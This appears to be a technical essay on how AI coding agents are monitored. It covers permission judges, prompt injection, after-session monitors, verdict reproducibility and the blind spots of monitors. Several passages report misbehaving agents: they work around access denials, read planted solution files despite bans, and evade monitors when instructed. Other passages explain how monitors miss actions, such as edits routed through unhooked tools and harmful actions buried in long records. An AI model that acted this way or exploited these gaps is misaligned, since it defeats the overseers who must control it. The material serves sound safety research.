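In auto mode, the judge receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. It does not receive the agent's own messages or the results of its tool calls.

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the judge because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch was definitely its own. Withholding tool results protects the judge from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a language model in a file or web page. Suppose a file contains instructions for the agent to send the project's passwords to some address. The judge never reads the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. A separate program scans tool results and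 warns the agent about suspicious ones.

Anthropic also tried giving the judge other combinations of evidence. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge worse at handling overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. The judge had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

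Without tool results, the judge often can't determine where a value came from. For example, if an agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic has since added a rule for a similar problem with deletions. If a command forcibly deletes a folder whose name appears only in earlier output, the judge blocks it until the agent or the user states the exact path.

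The same command can also do different things in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which by convention deletes files that the project can regenerate. A file in the project defines what the command does, and in one of the paper's two example projects, the command also deletes the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the command can't distinguish the two projects.

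The researchers' own system, Caper, lets the judge decide after seeing a command's effects. The harness runs each command in a sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files and networks the command can reach, and gives the judge a short report of what changed. The changes stay if the judge approves them; otherwise, the harness restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, and the update program also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its judge blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

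Wu and colleagues tested both systems on 102 tasks in which a program the user wanted to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in judge. Both judges ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the Claude model Anthropic uses, so the experiment tests auto mode's design, not the exact product.

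Making the judge stricter didn't solve the problem. Without the report, the researchers' own judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in damage. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. The report added almost nothing to the judge's median response time of about three seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each approved command.

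These tasks suit the method well because no user would have wanted the hidden damage. Caper would help less in case C. The sandbox has no network access, so the report would show only an attempt to contact the shared server. The judge would still have to work out what the user meant by "old branches".

Anthropic now gives the judge a few selected facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any and tells the judge. This gives the judge some of the missing information without exposing it to raw output, which could contain hidden instructions.

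### After a denial

When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. At first the denial included the judge's reason, but in most sessions the agent now receives only the words "Blocked by classifier", where "classifier" is Anthropic's name for the judge.

Letting the agent continue after a block makes false positives tolerable, because a wrongful block then usually leads to one retry. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with a hundred judged actions would have at least one wrongful block about a third of the time (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33), assuming independent errors. If every block ended the session, many long tasks would fail.

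The harness also counts denials. After 3 in a row or 20 in total, it stops relying on the judge and goes back to asking the user to approve actions. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the total. These limits catch both an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want and a judge that keeps blocking legitimate work because it lacks information about the project.

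In the original design, a session with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the harness now blocks the action and the agent keeps working. The judge still checks each new action.

### Later tests of auto mode

Ji and colleagues tested the judge on deliberately vague requests and found much higher error rates than Anthropic had reported. Among the 160 actions that reached the judge, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The miss rate was 81.0% when counting file edits that bypassed the judge. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the choice of tasks. Their requests concentrate on unclear authorisation, which also caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

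Anthropic's figures from August 2026 look better, but they measure different things. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that researchers had planted. Those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action often looks like reasonable problem-solving.

In a separate pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then revised the judge, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised judge caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with these results, so it is unclear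 whether the judge became better at distinguishing attacks from harmless actions or just flagged more of both.

Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. With the permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the test provides little evidence about how well the judge works.

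### OpenAI's after-session monitor

OpenAI offers its customers a blocking judge called Codex Auto-review, but it monitors its own employees' coding agents with a judge that reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes the March 2026 version, which is built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. The judge reads the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's reasoning, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. It then assigns a category and a severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases.

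A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can detect an intention that the actions don't show, while a judge that reads only actions can catch an agent that conceals its reasoning. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary. OpenAI's design exposes the judge to the agent's arguments and to any text the tools return. Human reviewers can correct a false alarm, but they don't normally read the sessions that the judge clears.

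By March the monitor had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of sessions. It covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as scheming, where an agent coherently pursues a hidden goal. About 1,000 sessions reached the moderate level, many of them tests by OpenAI's staff.

The main finding was that agents were too willing to work around restrictions. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways past it and eventually chose an approach that complied. OpenAI concluded that its standing instructions had encouraged this behaviour. After OpenAI rewrote them, similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

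A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, far below the 2% of public sessions that Transluce classed as severe. The two figures cover different users and use different definitions of severity, and Transluce found almost no severe cases in its own staff's sessions. OpenAI's count is hard to interpret without a miss rate, which the company can't yet measure confidently on real sessions. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every incident employees had reported themselves, but those were incidents people could notice. The monitor also performed perfectly in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

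A common objection is that OpenAI is using its latest model to check itself, so if the model had hidden goals, the judge might share them and not report them. One of the monitor's developers agrees that such collusion is a concern but thinks the most powerful models are still the best choice for now, mainly because the misbehaviour seen so far comes mostly from an obsession with completing the task. OpenAI also checks each session several times with different monitors, some of them older models. The developer also argued that to evade the monitor deliberately, an agent would first have to work out how, and its reasoning would probably reveal the plan.

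The first reason is partly circular, because much of the evidence that agents have no hidden goals comes from the monitor itself. Older models provide a more independent check, though they come from the same company and may share some faults.

The argument about reasoning has weakened since March. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI has nevertheless extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools. Inside the company, the monitoring system can now alert people who can stop the work.

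In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but an agent could also receive fewer flags only because its reasoning reveals less.

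## Reproducibility: whether the same evidence gets the same verdict

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol assumes that its monitor treats the same behaviour the same way each time. The evidence supports only part of rule-based monitors' reputation for being more consistent than judges. The word "reproducible" also causes confusion because it can refer to at least five properties.

### Five properties

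A monitor is repeatable if it gives the same output when it runs again on the same evidence. It is portable if the output stays the same across machines and software versions. It is stable if irrelevant changes, such as a reworded message or a renamed variable, don't affect the verdict. It is recomputable if an outsider who has the evidence can work out the verdict without trusting the monitor's owner, and it is correct if the verdict is right.

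A monitor can have each of these properties without the next one:

| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Portability | A judge gives the same answer every time on one server, but the opposite answer after the provider updates the model. |
| Portability | Stability | A rule accepts a claim of passing tests only if the trace contains the command `pytest`. On every machine, it wrongly flags a session that ran the same tests with `make test`. |
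| Stability | Recomputability | A company's judge gives steady verdicts however agents phrase their messages, but the company keeps the model and the policy private. |
| Recomputability | Correctness | Anyone with the trace can apply the rule against pushing untested code. The rule still accepts a push after the agent has weakened the tests. |

A more consistent monitor can also be less accurate. A judge that flags a certain kind of misconduct nine times in ten is more useful than a rule that never flags it, even though the rule is more consistent.

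### Why judges vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same scores produce the same text, but the scores can vary between runs on the same input.

Each score comes from long sums, and computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

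In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits each long sum into blocks, which changes the order in which it adds the numbers. A judge's verdict on one user's command can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

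These differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. If a judge answers with a single token, as in the first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, they can change the verdict only when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. If a judge reasons before it answers, near ties can occur at more points, and one different word early on can change the rest of its reasoning.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. It then replaced the routines for operations such as matrix multiplication with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these versions, all 1,000 outputs were identical. LMSYS used this work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers. Developers who use a model through a company's online service depend on that company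 to offer such a mode.

Batch-invariant computation makes a judge give the same verdict every time it sees identical evidence, but in a borderline case an extra space in the evidence could still reverse that verdict. Repeatability can also hide useful information, because a verdict that changes between runs is a sign that the case is close.

### Static analysers vary too

Simple rules give the same verdict on the same evidence, because comparing a file path with a list involves no rounding and doesn't depend on what other users are doing. Large static analysers are more complicated, and their results can vary.

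Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, tested 12 popular open-source analysers on a range of programs and settings and found previously unknown variation in eight of the tools. For three of the eight, they had found no past reports or fixes of such problems. The released data from an earlier version of the study, *Artifact for An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis* (2023), list which findings appeared in which repetitions. If an analyser only sometimes reports a flow of data from a password file to a log, a monitor using it could block the code on one run and pass it on the next.

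Most of the past problems that Miao and colleagues classified had one of three causes. Some analysers split their work among threads that run at the same time, and the result depends on which thread finishes first. Others process an unordered collection as if its items had a fixed order. The third cause is a mistake in the logic of the analysis.

Ruff's *[ty] Remove some nondeterminism in constraint set tests* addresses an ordering problem of this sort in ty, a Python type checker. The program used an arbitrary internal order for some of its data, so the developers recorded where each item appeared in the source code and sorted by that instead. As with batch-invariant computation for judges, the variation was an engineering fault that developers could fix.

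Some analysers also give different results on different machines. Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to prove that industrial programs are free of certain errors, relies on the host computer's arithmetic. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* warns that results may differ between platforms, because the standard for this arithmetic allows a computer to keep more precision than the program requests.

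Time limits can have a similar effect. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) found that analysers could process only 58% of Android apps, on average, within an hour. With a limit like that, a fast computer may finish an analysis that a slow one abandons. The study also found that tools using similar algorithms sometimes produced very different call graphs, which are maps of the functions that each function can call. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (2026) found inconsistencies within and between four frameworks for analysing Java programs. To recompute a verdict, an outsider therefore needs the exact tool, version and settings as well as the name of the algorithm.

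Stability is a problem for analysers as well. Researchers can test it through metamorphic testing, where they change a program in a way that should have a known effect on the result, or none, and compare the results before and after. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code* (2024) used this method to find 14 new faults in analysers that caused missed errors or false alarms, 11 of which the tools' developers confirmed.

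### The arithmetic of repetition

Developers can reduce random variation in a judge by running it several times and taking the majority verdict. Suppose a judge flags a particular case 90% of the time. Two runs agree if both flag the case or neither does, which happens with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

If the judge runs five times independently, the probability that at least three runs flag the case is

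10(0.9³)(0.1²) + 5(0.9⁴)(0.1) + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

Two such five-run votes would agree with each other about 98% of the time, compared with 82% for single runs.

This improvement depends on how the variation is spread across cases. A judge's verdicts would also agree with each other 82% of the time if they were perfectly consistent on 64% of cases and as random as coin tosses on the other 36%, since 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82. Voting wouldn't make this judge more consistent, because the majority of five coin tosses is as random as a single toss. A developer has to run each case many times to distinguish the two situations.

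Voting also strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has. If the case that the judge flags 90% of the time is harmless, a five-run vote raises the probability of a false alarm from 90% to 99.1%. If a model usually treats "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, as auto mode's judge once did, most of the five runs will repeat the mistake.

### Agreement between different judges

Using different models might help if they make different mistakes. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from different companies on agents' runs of small machine-learning tasks. Each task contained a shortcut that raised an agent's score on public test data but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs was reward hacking. Their evidence included the trace, the final code and the scores on both sets of data.

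The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude, gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a company whose models were not among the agents, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%.

Seeing the scores probably made it easier for the judges to agree. In two of the three tasks, the shortcut produced a large gap between public and hidden scores, and Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on about 97% of runs. In the third task, the correct answers were random, so the judges had to decide when a good public score was more than luck. Claude flagged 11.7% of these runs and GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0%. They agreed on 86.4%, but at those flag rates they would agree on about 72% by chance, so kappa was only 0.52. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for noise.

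The researchers also collected 31 human verdicts, mostly on difficult cases, and kept 25 after removing unclear ones. Each judge matched the human verdict on 19 of the 25 and disagreed on six. Where the two judges agreed, they matched the human verdict on 18 of 23 cases. If those 23 are among the 25, as the totals suggest, the judges made the same choice on five of the six cases each got wrong, so a second judge would have exposed only one of the first one's six mistakes. The sample is too small and selective to give a general error rate.

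### Moving the judgement into the rule

A written threshold would have removed the disagreement about luck in BaitBench's third task, but someone would have had to choose it. *CAN LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) measured how much such a choice can matter.

In one experiment, language models wrote harnesses for playing unfamiliar computer games and then revised them, 54 times in total. To learn which habits went with better scores, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol label each revision twice, using fixed written definitions and without access to the later scores. The two passes agreed closely on how broadly a revision changed the harness (kappa 0.96), but much less on how the reviser had reasoned about its use of resources (kappa 0.29). The model, evidence and definitions were the same in both passes, so repeatability depended heavily on the question the model was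 answering.

Lehmann and Vahdati then checked two of the labels with scripts that used no language model. They fixed the scripts' rules before looking at any labels or scores, and recorded a hash of the code so that any later change could be detected. The scripts measured the breadth of a revision by counting files and lines. Two versions matched the model's breadth labels on 51 and 52 of the 54 revisions, with kappas of 0.90 and 0.91.

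The other label was harder to define. It recorded whether the reviser took further action in response to a result after an edit, such as a failed test, or just reported the result and finished. Lehmann and Vahdati tried three definitions. The last column below shows the average score change, on a scale from 0 to 100, for revisions with further action minus the average for those without.

| Source of the labels | Matches with the model's labels | Kappa | Difference in score change |
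|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | −3.24 |
| Script: action after a failure | 46 of 54 | 0.64 | +0.48 |
| Script: action after any result | 43 of 54 | 0.55 | −2.39 |
| Script: repair linked to a short trial run | 48 of 54 | 0.74 | −0.17 |

Under the model's labels, further action was associated with worse results. Under the first script's labels, it was associated with slightly better results, and under the third script's labels there was almost no difference. All four estimates are compatible with no difference. The negative association under the model's labels depended on seven revisions that the model labelled as further action and the first script did not. Scores fell by an average of 5.38 points after those seven revisions, but rose by an average of 2.18 after the 11 that both labelled as further action.

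Each script always gives the same labels, and anyone with the records can recompute them. But the three scripts disagree because each uses a different definition of a response to a result. Whoever writes a script makes that judgement once, in the definition, instead of case by case. Readers can inspect the definition, and the script applies it equally to every case, but anyone who sees only the final number may not realise that another reasonable definition would have changed it. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which definition is best.

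### When the monitor changes

A monitor's verdicts can also change because its owner updates it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's blocking judge for Codex, a separate agent that reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In July 2026 OpenAI changed this judge's prompt and had to reverse the change within days.

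The new prompt arrived in Codex 0.144.0, which came out on 9 July according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026). *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on an independent blog, quotes the 13 July release note for version 0.144.2, in which OpenAI says it restored the earlier policy after "a prompting regression". According to the article, the new prompt had led the judge to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. The quoted note doesn't describe the symptoms or give an error rate, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

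OpenAI also restored the earlier request format and tool behaviour, which can affect a judge's verdicts just as its policy can. The choice of model can also affect them. In an early version of the feature, according to OpenAI's description as reproduced by Navigara, the judge ran on GPT-5.4 if the user's provider offered it and otherwise on the same model as the agent, so two users could submit the same action to different judges. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a release from 18 November that made further changes to what the judge reads.

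A provider can also change a model without telling its users. Lehmann and Vahdati used services that didn't give dated model versions, so they couldn't rule out updates during their experiment.

Updates to rules change verdicts as well. For example, Kekatos and colleagues' monitor flagged more attacks in the same recordings after they corrected its labelling errors. Coverity, which sells a static analyser, found that such improvements weren't always welcome. According to AcaWiki's *A few billion lines of code later*, a summary of an article about the company's experience, an upgrade that caught more bugs made managers' figures look worse, and users cared more about getting the same results each time than about finding more bugs.

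Before releasing an update, a developer can run the old and new versions of a monitor on a stored set of sessions and compare the verdicts. With rules, the developer can usually trace each changed verdict to a changed line. This isn't possible with a language model judge, because adding a sentence about data theft to its prompt may also change its verdicts on unrelated actions. The developer also needs to run each version of the judge several times, because a judge that repeats its verdict only 82% of the time would change 18% of its verdicts between two runs without any update.

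### Does accountability require a deterministic monitor?

Variation in judges' verdicts suggests an argument for relying on rules whenever someone has to answer for the result:

1. If a monitor blocks an action or reports misconduct, the people affected should be able to check its verdict.
2. To check a verdict, they must be able to run the monitor again on the same evidence and get the same result.
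3. Only a deterministic monitor guarantees the same result.
4. Rule-based monitors are deterministic and judges are not.

Therefore, only rule-based monitors can provide accountability.

The fourth premise is false as a general statement. Miao and colleagues found that most of the analysers they tested gave varying results, and batch-invariant computation can make a judge deterministic. The third premise is true by definition, but outsiders may be unable to check a deterministic monitor if its owner keeps the model or the rules private. The first premise is hard to reject when a verdict has serious consequences, though it matters less when a mistaken block only makes the agent retry once.

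The second premise is the most doubtful. People check human decisions without repeating them. An appeal court, for example, examines the record of a trial instead of holding it again before a new jury. Similarly, a language model judge could support each flag with evidence that others can verify. If it reports that an agent claimed its tests had passed but never ran them after the last edit, anyone with a reliable trace can check the report. Ghosh's Truthgate takes this approach and produces verdicts that others can re-check.

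Lehmann and Vahdati released GPT-5.6 Sol's labels from both passes, its reasons for each label and their analysis scripts. A reader can recompute the results from those labels and challenge any that look wrong, even if the model would give different ones today.

This reply works better for flags than for cleared sessions. A flag can point to specific steps in the trace, but a judge that finds nothing wrong often has no specific evidence to cite. An outsider who suspects that it missed something has to review the whole session, whereas they could rerun a public rule on every session with little effort. Checkable evidence also doesn't ensure equal treatment, because a judge may flag one user's session and clear an identical one from someone else. The first user would then have a reason to complain, even if the evidence for each verdict were accurate.

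People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about the verdict. In case C, they could agree on what the user wrote and what the agent deleted, but disagree about whether the request allowed the deletion. A rule would give the same verdict every time, but only because its author had already decided how much permission such a request gives.

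## What each kind of monitor can and cannot cover

Coverage can refer to which events reach a monitor, which properties its rules or policy can express, or which instances it catches. A monitor meant to detect weakened tests will fail if it never receives edits made through the shell, or if its rules can express only "a test file changed". Even without these gaps, it may miss a particular weakened test.

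A theorem from computability theory, often cited against static analysis, proves that both static analysis and language model judges have permanent blind spots. The theorem does not apply to many useful checks on agents.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose a developer wants a checker that reads any program and determines whether running it would delete a file outside the project. The checker must always answer and always be right. No such checker can exist:

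1. Suppose it did exist.
2. Someone could then write a program, D, that runs the checker on D's own code. (Standard techniques let a program obtain its own code.)
3. If the checker answers that D will delete a file, D stops without deleting anything. If the checker answers that D won't, D deletes one.
4. The checker is therefore wrong about D, which contradicts step 1.

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved the same result not just for deletion but for every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it contains the word "delete". A text pattern can detect the word perfectly, but its presence is a poor guide to what the program does.

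A static analyser therefore has to miss some bad programs, flag some harmless ones or sometimes give no answer. It is sound for a type of error if it warns about every program that can make the error, and complete if it warns only about those programs. An analyser that always answers can't be both. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) explains that sound analysers over-approximate, meaning they also allow for behaviour that never occurs in any run. The earlier false warning about dividing by `step` is an example.

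Few practical tools are fully sound. Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately leaves out a few features that are hard to analyse, such as code that a program generates while it runs. If an agent's code uses one of these features, a soundy analyser can miss an error that it would have caught elsewhere.

A "sound" static analysis catches all bugs, whereas a "sound" dynamic analysis, which observes a running program, usually means one that warns only of real bugs (Smaragdakis, 2016).

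### What the theorem leaves open

A language model judge is also a program, so the same argument applies to it. If D runs the judge on its own code and then does the opposite of what the judge predicts, the judge is wrong about D. Making the judge random doesn't help, because if it were right more than half the time on every program, computing its more likely answer for each one would give a perfect checker, which can't exist.

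The theorem is also about all possible programs. D is constructed only to defeat the checker, and an agent fixing a date format is unlikely to write anything like it. The theorem gives no information about how common hard cases are in ordinary code.

For monitoring agents, the more important fact is that a recorded trace is a finite list of past events, not a program. A monitor can always determine whether the tests passed after the last edit by reading the list once. Rice's theorem doesn't limit such checks, because it applies to predictions of what a script will do. A monitor can also avoid having to predict a command's effects by running it in a sandbox and recording the changes, as Wu and colleagues' system does.

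However, some questions about a session can't be answered from its trace, as in the case of information leaks discussed earlier. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, works out how well a monitor can do in such cases. The setting is an assistant that serves several customers and sometimes gives one customer another's data. The monitor sees only the request and the reply. Let p₁ be the probability that it blocks a leak and p₀ the probability that it blocks a clean reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on leaks and on clean replies, is

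½[p₁ + (1 − p₀)] = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀).

The difference p₁ − p₀ can't exceed the total variation distance, TV, which measures how different leaks and clean replies look, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never look alike. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most ½ + ½TV, whether the monitor is a rule or a judge. If a customer receives a stranger's address that looks just as plausible as their own, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than chance.

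Xu tested nine language models as judges. When TV was 0, they performed at chance, as any judge must. When TV was 1, each leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program that compared the value with a list of valid ones was right every time, while the judges averaged 60.9%. In a related experiment, telling the judges to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of their weakness came from a vague policy. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so current judges may need less guidance, but they too cannot beat chance when TV is 0.

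Extra evidence can raise that limit. When the system ran the same request again with the other customers' data changed, judges that received both replies and a rule for comparing them reached 90.0%. Judges that had to imagine the second reply stayed at chance.

### Permission depends on what the user meant

A similar argument concerns authorisation. In case C, the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent deletes branches on a shared server:

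1. Whether the user authorised the deletion depends on what the user meant.
2. Two users could write the same request and mean different things, one only the branches on their own machine and the other the shared ones too.
3. The agent could take exactly the same actions in both sessions, so the code and the trace would be identical.
4. A monitor that sees only the code and the trace has no basis for treating the two sessions differently.

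Therefore, no such monitor can always be right about authorisation.

This conclusion applies to both judges and rules, but one can still guess better than the other. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users who write this request mean only their own machine. A monitor that always blocks the shared deletion is right 80 times, and no monitor with the same evidence can do better. A judge has learned from a lot of text how people use phrases like "clean up", so it can make reasonable guesses about requests nobody anticipated, while a rule's author would have to list the phrases in advance.

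One could challenge the first premise by arguing that authorisation depends on what users said, not on what they privately meant, much as a signed contract binds people who misread it. Auto mode comes close to this view by requiring specific consent. Under this standard, the trace contains all the evidence needed to decide whether an action was authorised, but the monitor will block some deletions that users wanted. A judge must still decide whether a message is specific enough, and auto mode's judge often got this wrong.

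Another reply is to record permission in a form that a program can check. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to Codex's blocking judge, describes several ways to do this. Developers can write command rules and list the directories where the agent may write. A user can also approve an action that the judge has refused. The approval covers only that exact action and one retry, and the judge can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

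When permissions are written down, the monitor only has to check whether an action falls within them, rather than work out what the user wanted. A simple rule can often do this. In case C, a developer could allow the agent to delete local branches and require approval for anything on the server.

Whoever writes the permissions has to predict what the agent will need. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask, and if they are too broad, they allow actions that nobody intended. OpenAI recommends allowing precise commands such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, and warns that allowing every command that starts with `python` can remove the boundary the judge is supposed to guard. Users give agents short requests partly to avoid specifying every step, and detailed permissions bring back some of that work.

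### Events that never reach the monitor

Even a monitor with a perfect rule will miss an action it never receives. Markus Eisele gives an example in DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026). He wanted an agent to change some Java source files and leave the rest of the project alone, so he attached a check to the agent's file-writing tool. The agent made the two requested edits with a different tool that applies patches, so neither edit passed through the check. The edits were harmless, and the agent hadn't tried to avoid the check.

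Eisele then extended the check to four editing tools. It blocked an edit to a file the agent was allowed to change, because the tool's arguments didn't arrive in the documented format. After a fix, the check worked for all four tools, but not for edits made through shell commands. Written permissions therefore also need maintenance, since a check has to cover every tool that can make a change and read each tool's arguments correctly.

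Some gaps are deliberate. Codex's judge reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so it doesn't review routine actions inside the sandbox, such as editing a test in the project (case A) or adding a special case to a function (case B). The deletion in case C needs network access, so the judge reviews it if the sandbox blocks the network. This design limits damage to other systems and keeps the agent fast, but a developer who cares about code quality needs another check before merging. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar gap for ordinary edits.

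Static analysers can skip code without making this obvious. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep on 20,000 versions of C and C++ projects. Every run reported success, but in 79% of runs the log contained warnings that Semgrep had failed to parse some code or had run out of time. A developer who looked only at the final status would take "no findings" to mean that the tool had examined everything.

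A check can also receive all the code but miss a vulnerability because it examines the code in pieces. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) collects Python vulnerabilities that developers introduced over several commits (saved sets of changes). A scanner that examines each commit separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, which is a risk when agents commit their work in small steps.

### Sessions that are too long to read well

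A judge can receive a whole trace and still overlook part of it. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), Martin and Roger tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges on records of coding sessions, including some in which the agent disabled a firewall. The judges missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in the original records.

The position of the dangerous action also affected the judges, which performed worst when it was in the middle of the record. Without extended reasoning, one judge's detection rate fell to 5% when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the original record and 100,000 came after it. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning was much less affected.

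Running the judge at several points during the session helped, because one of those runs could then come soon after the harmful action. Reminders to look for harmful actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones surrounded by long stretches of harmless activity. Newer models have replaced all three judges, so the exact rates may be out of date. But each attack in *Classifier Context Rot* took up only a short part of the session, and attacks spread over many steps could be harder to detect.

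Long records can also make judges too suspicious. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, asked seven Claude models to rate how suspicious an agent's bank transfers were, from 1 to 5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average difference in rating between bad and harmless sessions fell almost to zero in records of more than 50,000 tokens. When the researchers had one model extract the relevant facts and another judge only those facts, the difference rose above 1.5 points for most types of violation.

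Shorter input may not be the only reason for the improvement. As in Xu's experiment, part of the gain may have come from telling the judge what to look for. The extraction prompts were specific to each type of violation, whereas the original judge had a general prompt. That prompt also said that actions without explicit authorisation weren't suspicious, although some violations were payments that broke the user's limits.

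Simple trace rules work as well late in a long session as they do early on. The rule against pushing untested code, for example, needs only one stored value, no matter how many actions the agent has taken. The only effect of a longer session is that wrong labels and missing events have more chances to occur.

### Building the forbidden opportunity into the task

Researchers can avoid many of these gaps if they design the agent's environment. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) planted opportunities for cheating in text-based games. In a word-guessing game, for example, a file contained the answer, and a program recorded whether the agent opened it. Other games had a deliberate bug or a file with the opponent's private instructions. The researchers defined each form of cheating in advance as a condition on the agent's actions, so a rule could detect it without a judge.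 Across 12 models, agents used a planted opportunity in an average of 17.2% of runs.

In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni applied the method to 89 programming and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They added a folder with the solution and tests to each task, and the operating system recorded every access to those files. They ran each of five models on every task five times, once with no warning and once with each of four increasingly specific warnings, which produced 2,225 traces.

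Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and a ban on reading solutions or tests reduced it to zero. The general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and Gemini still opened the files in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt explicitly told it not to read the folder.

The researchers call their method "sound but not complete". It is sound in the dynamic sense that every flag corresponds to a real access, but incomplete because it misses any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files. They therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

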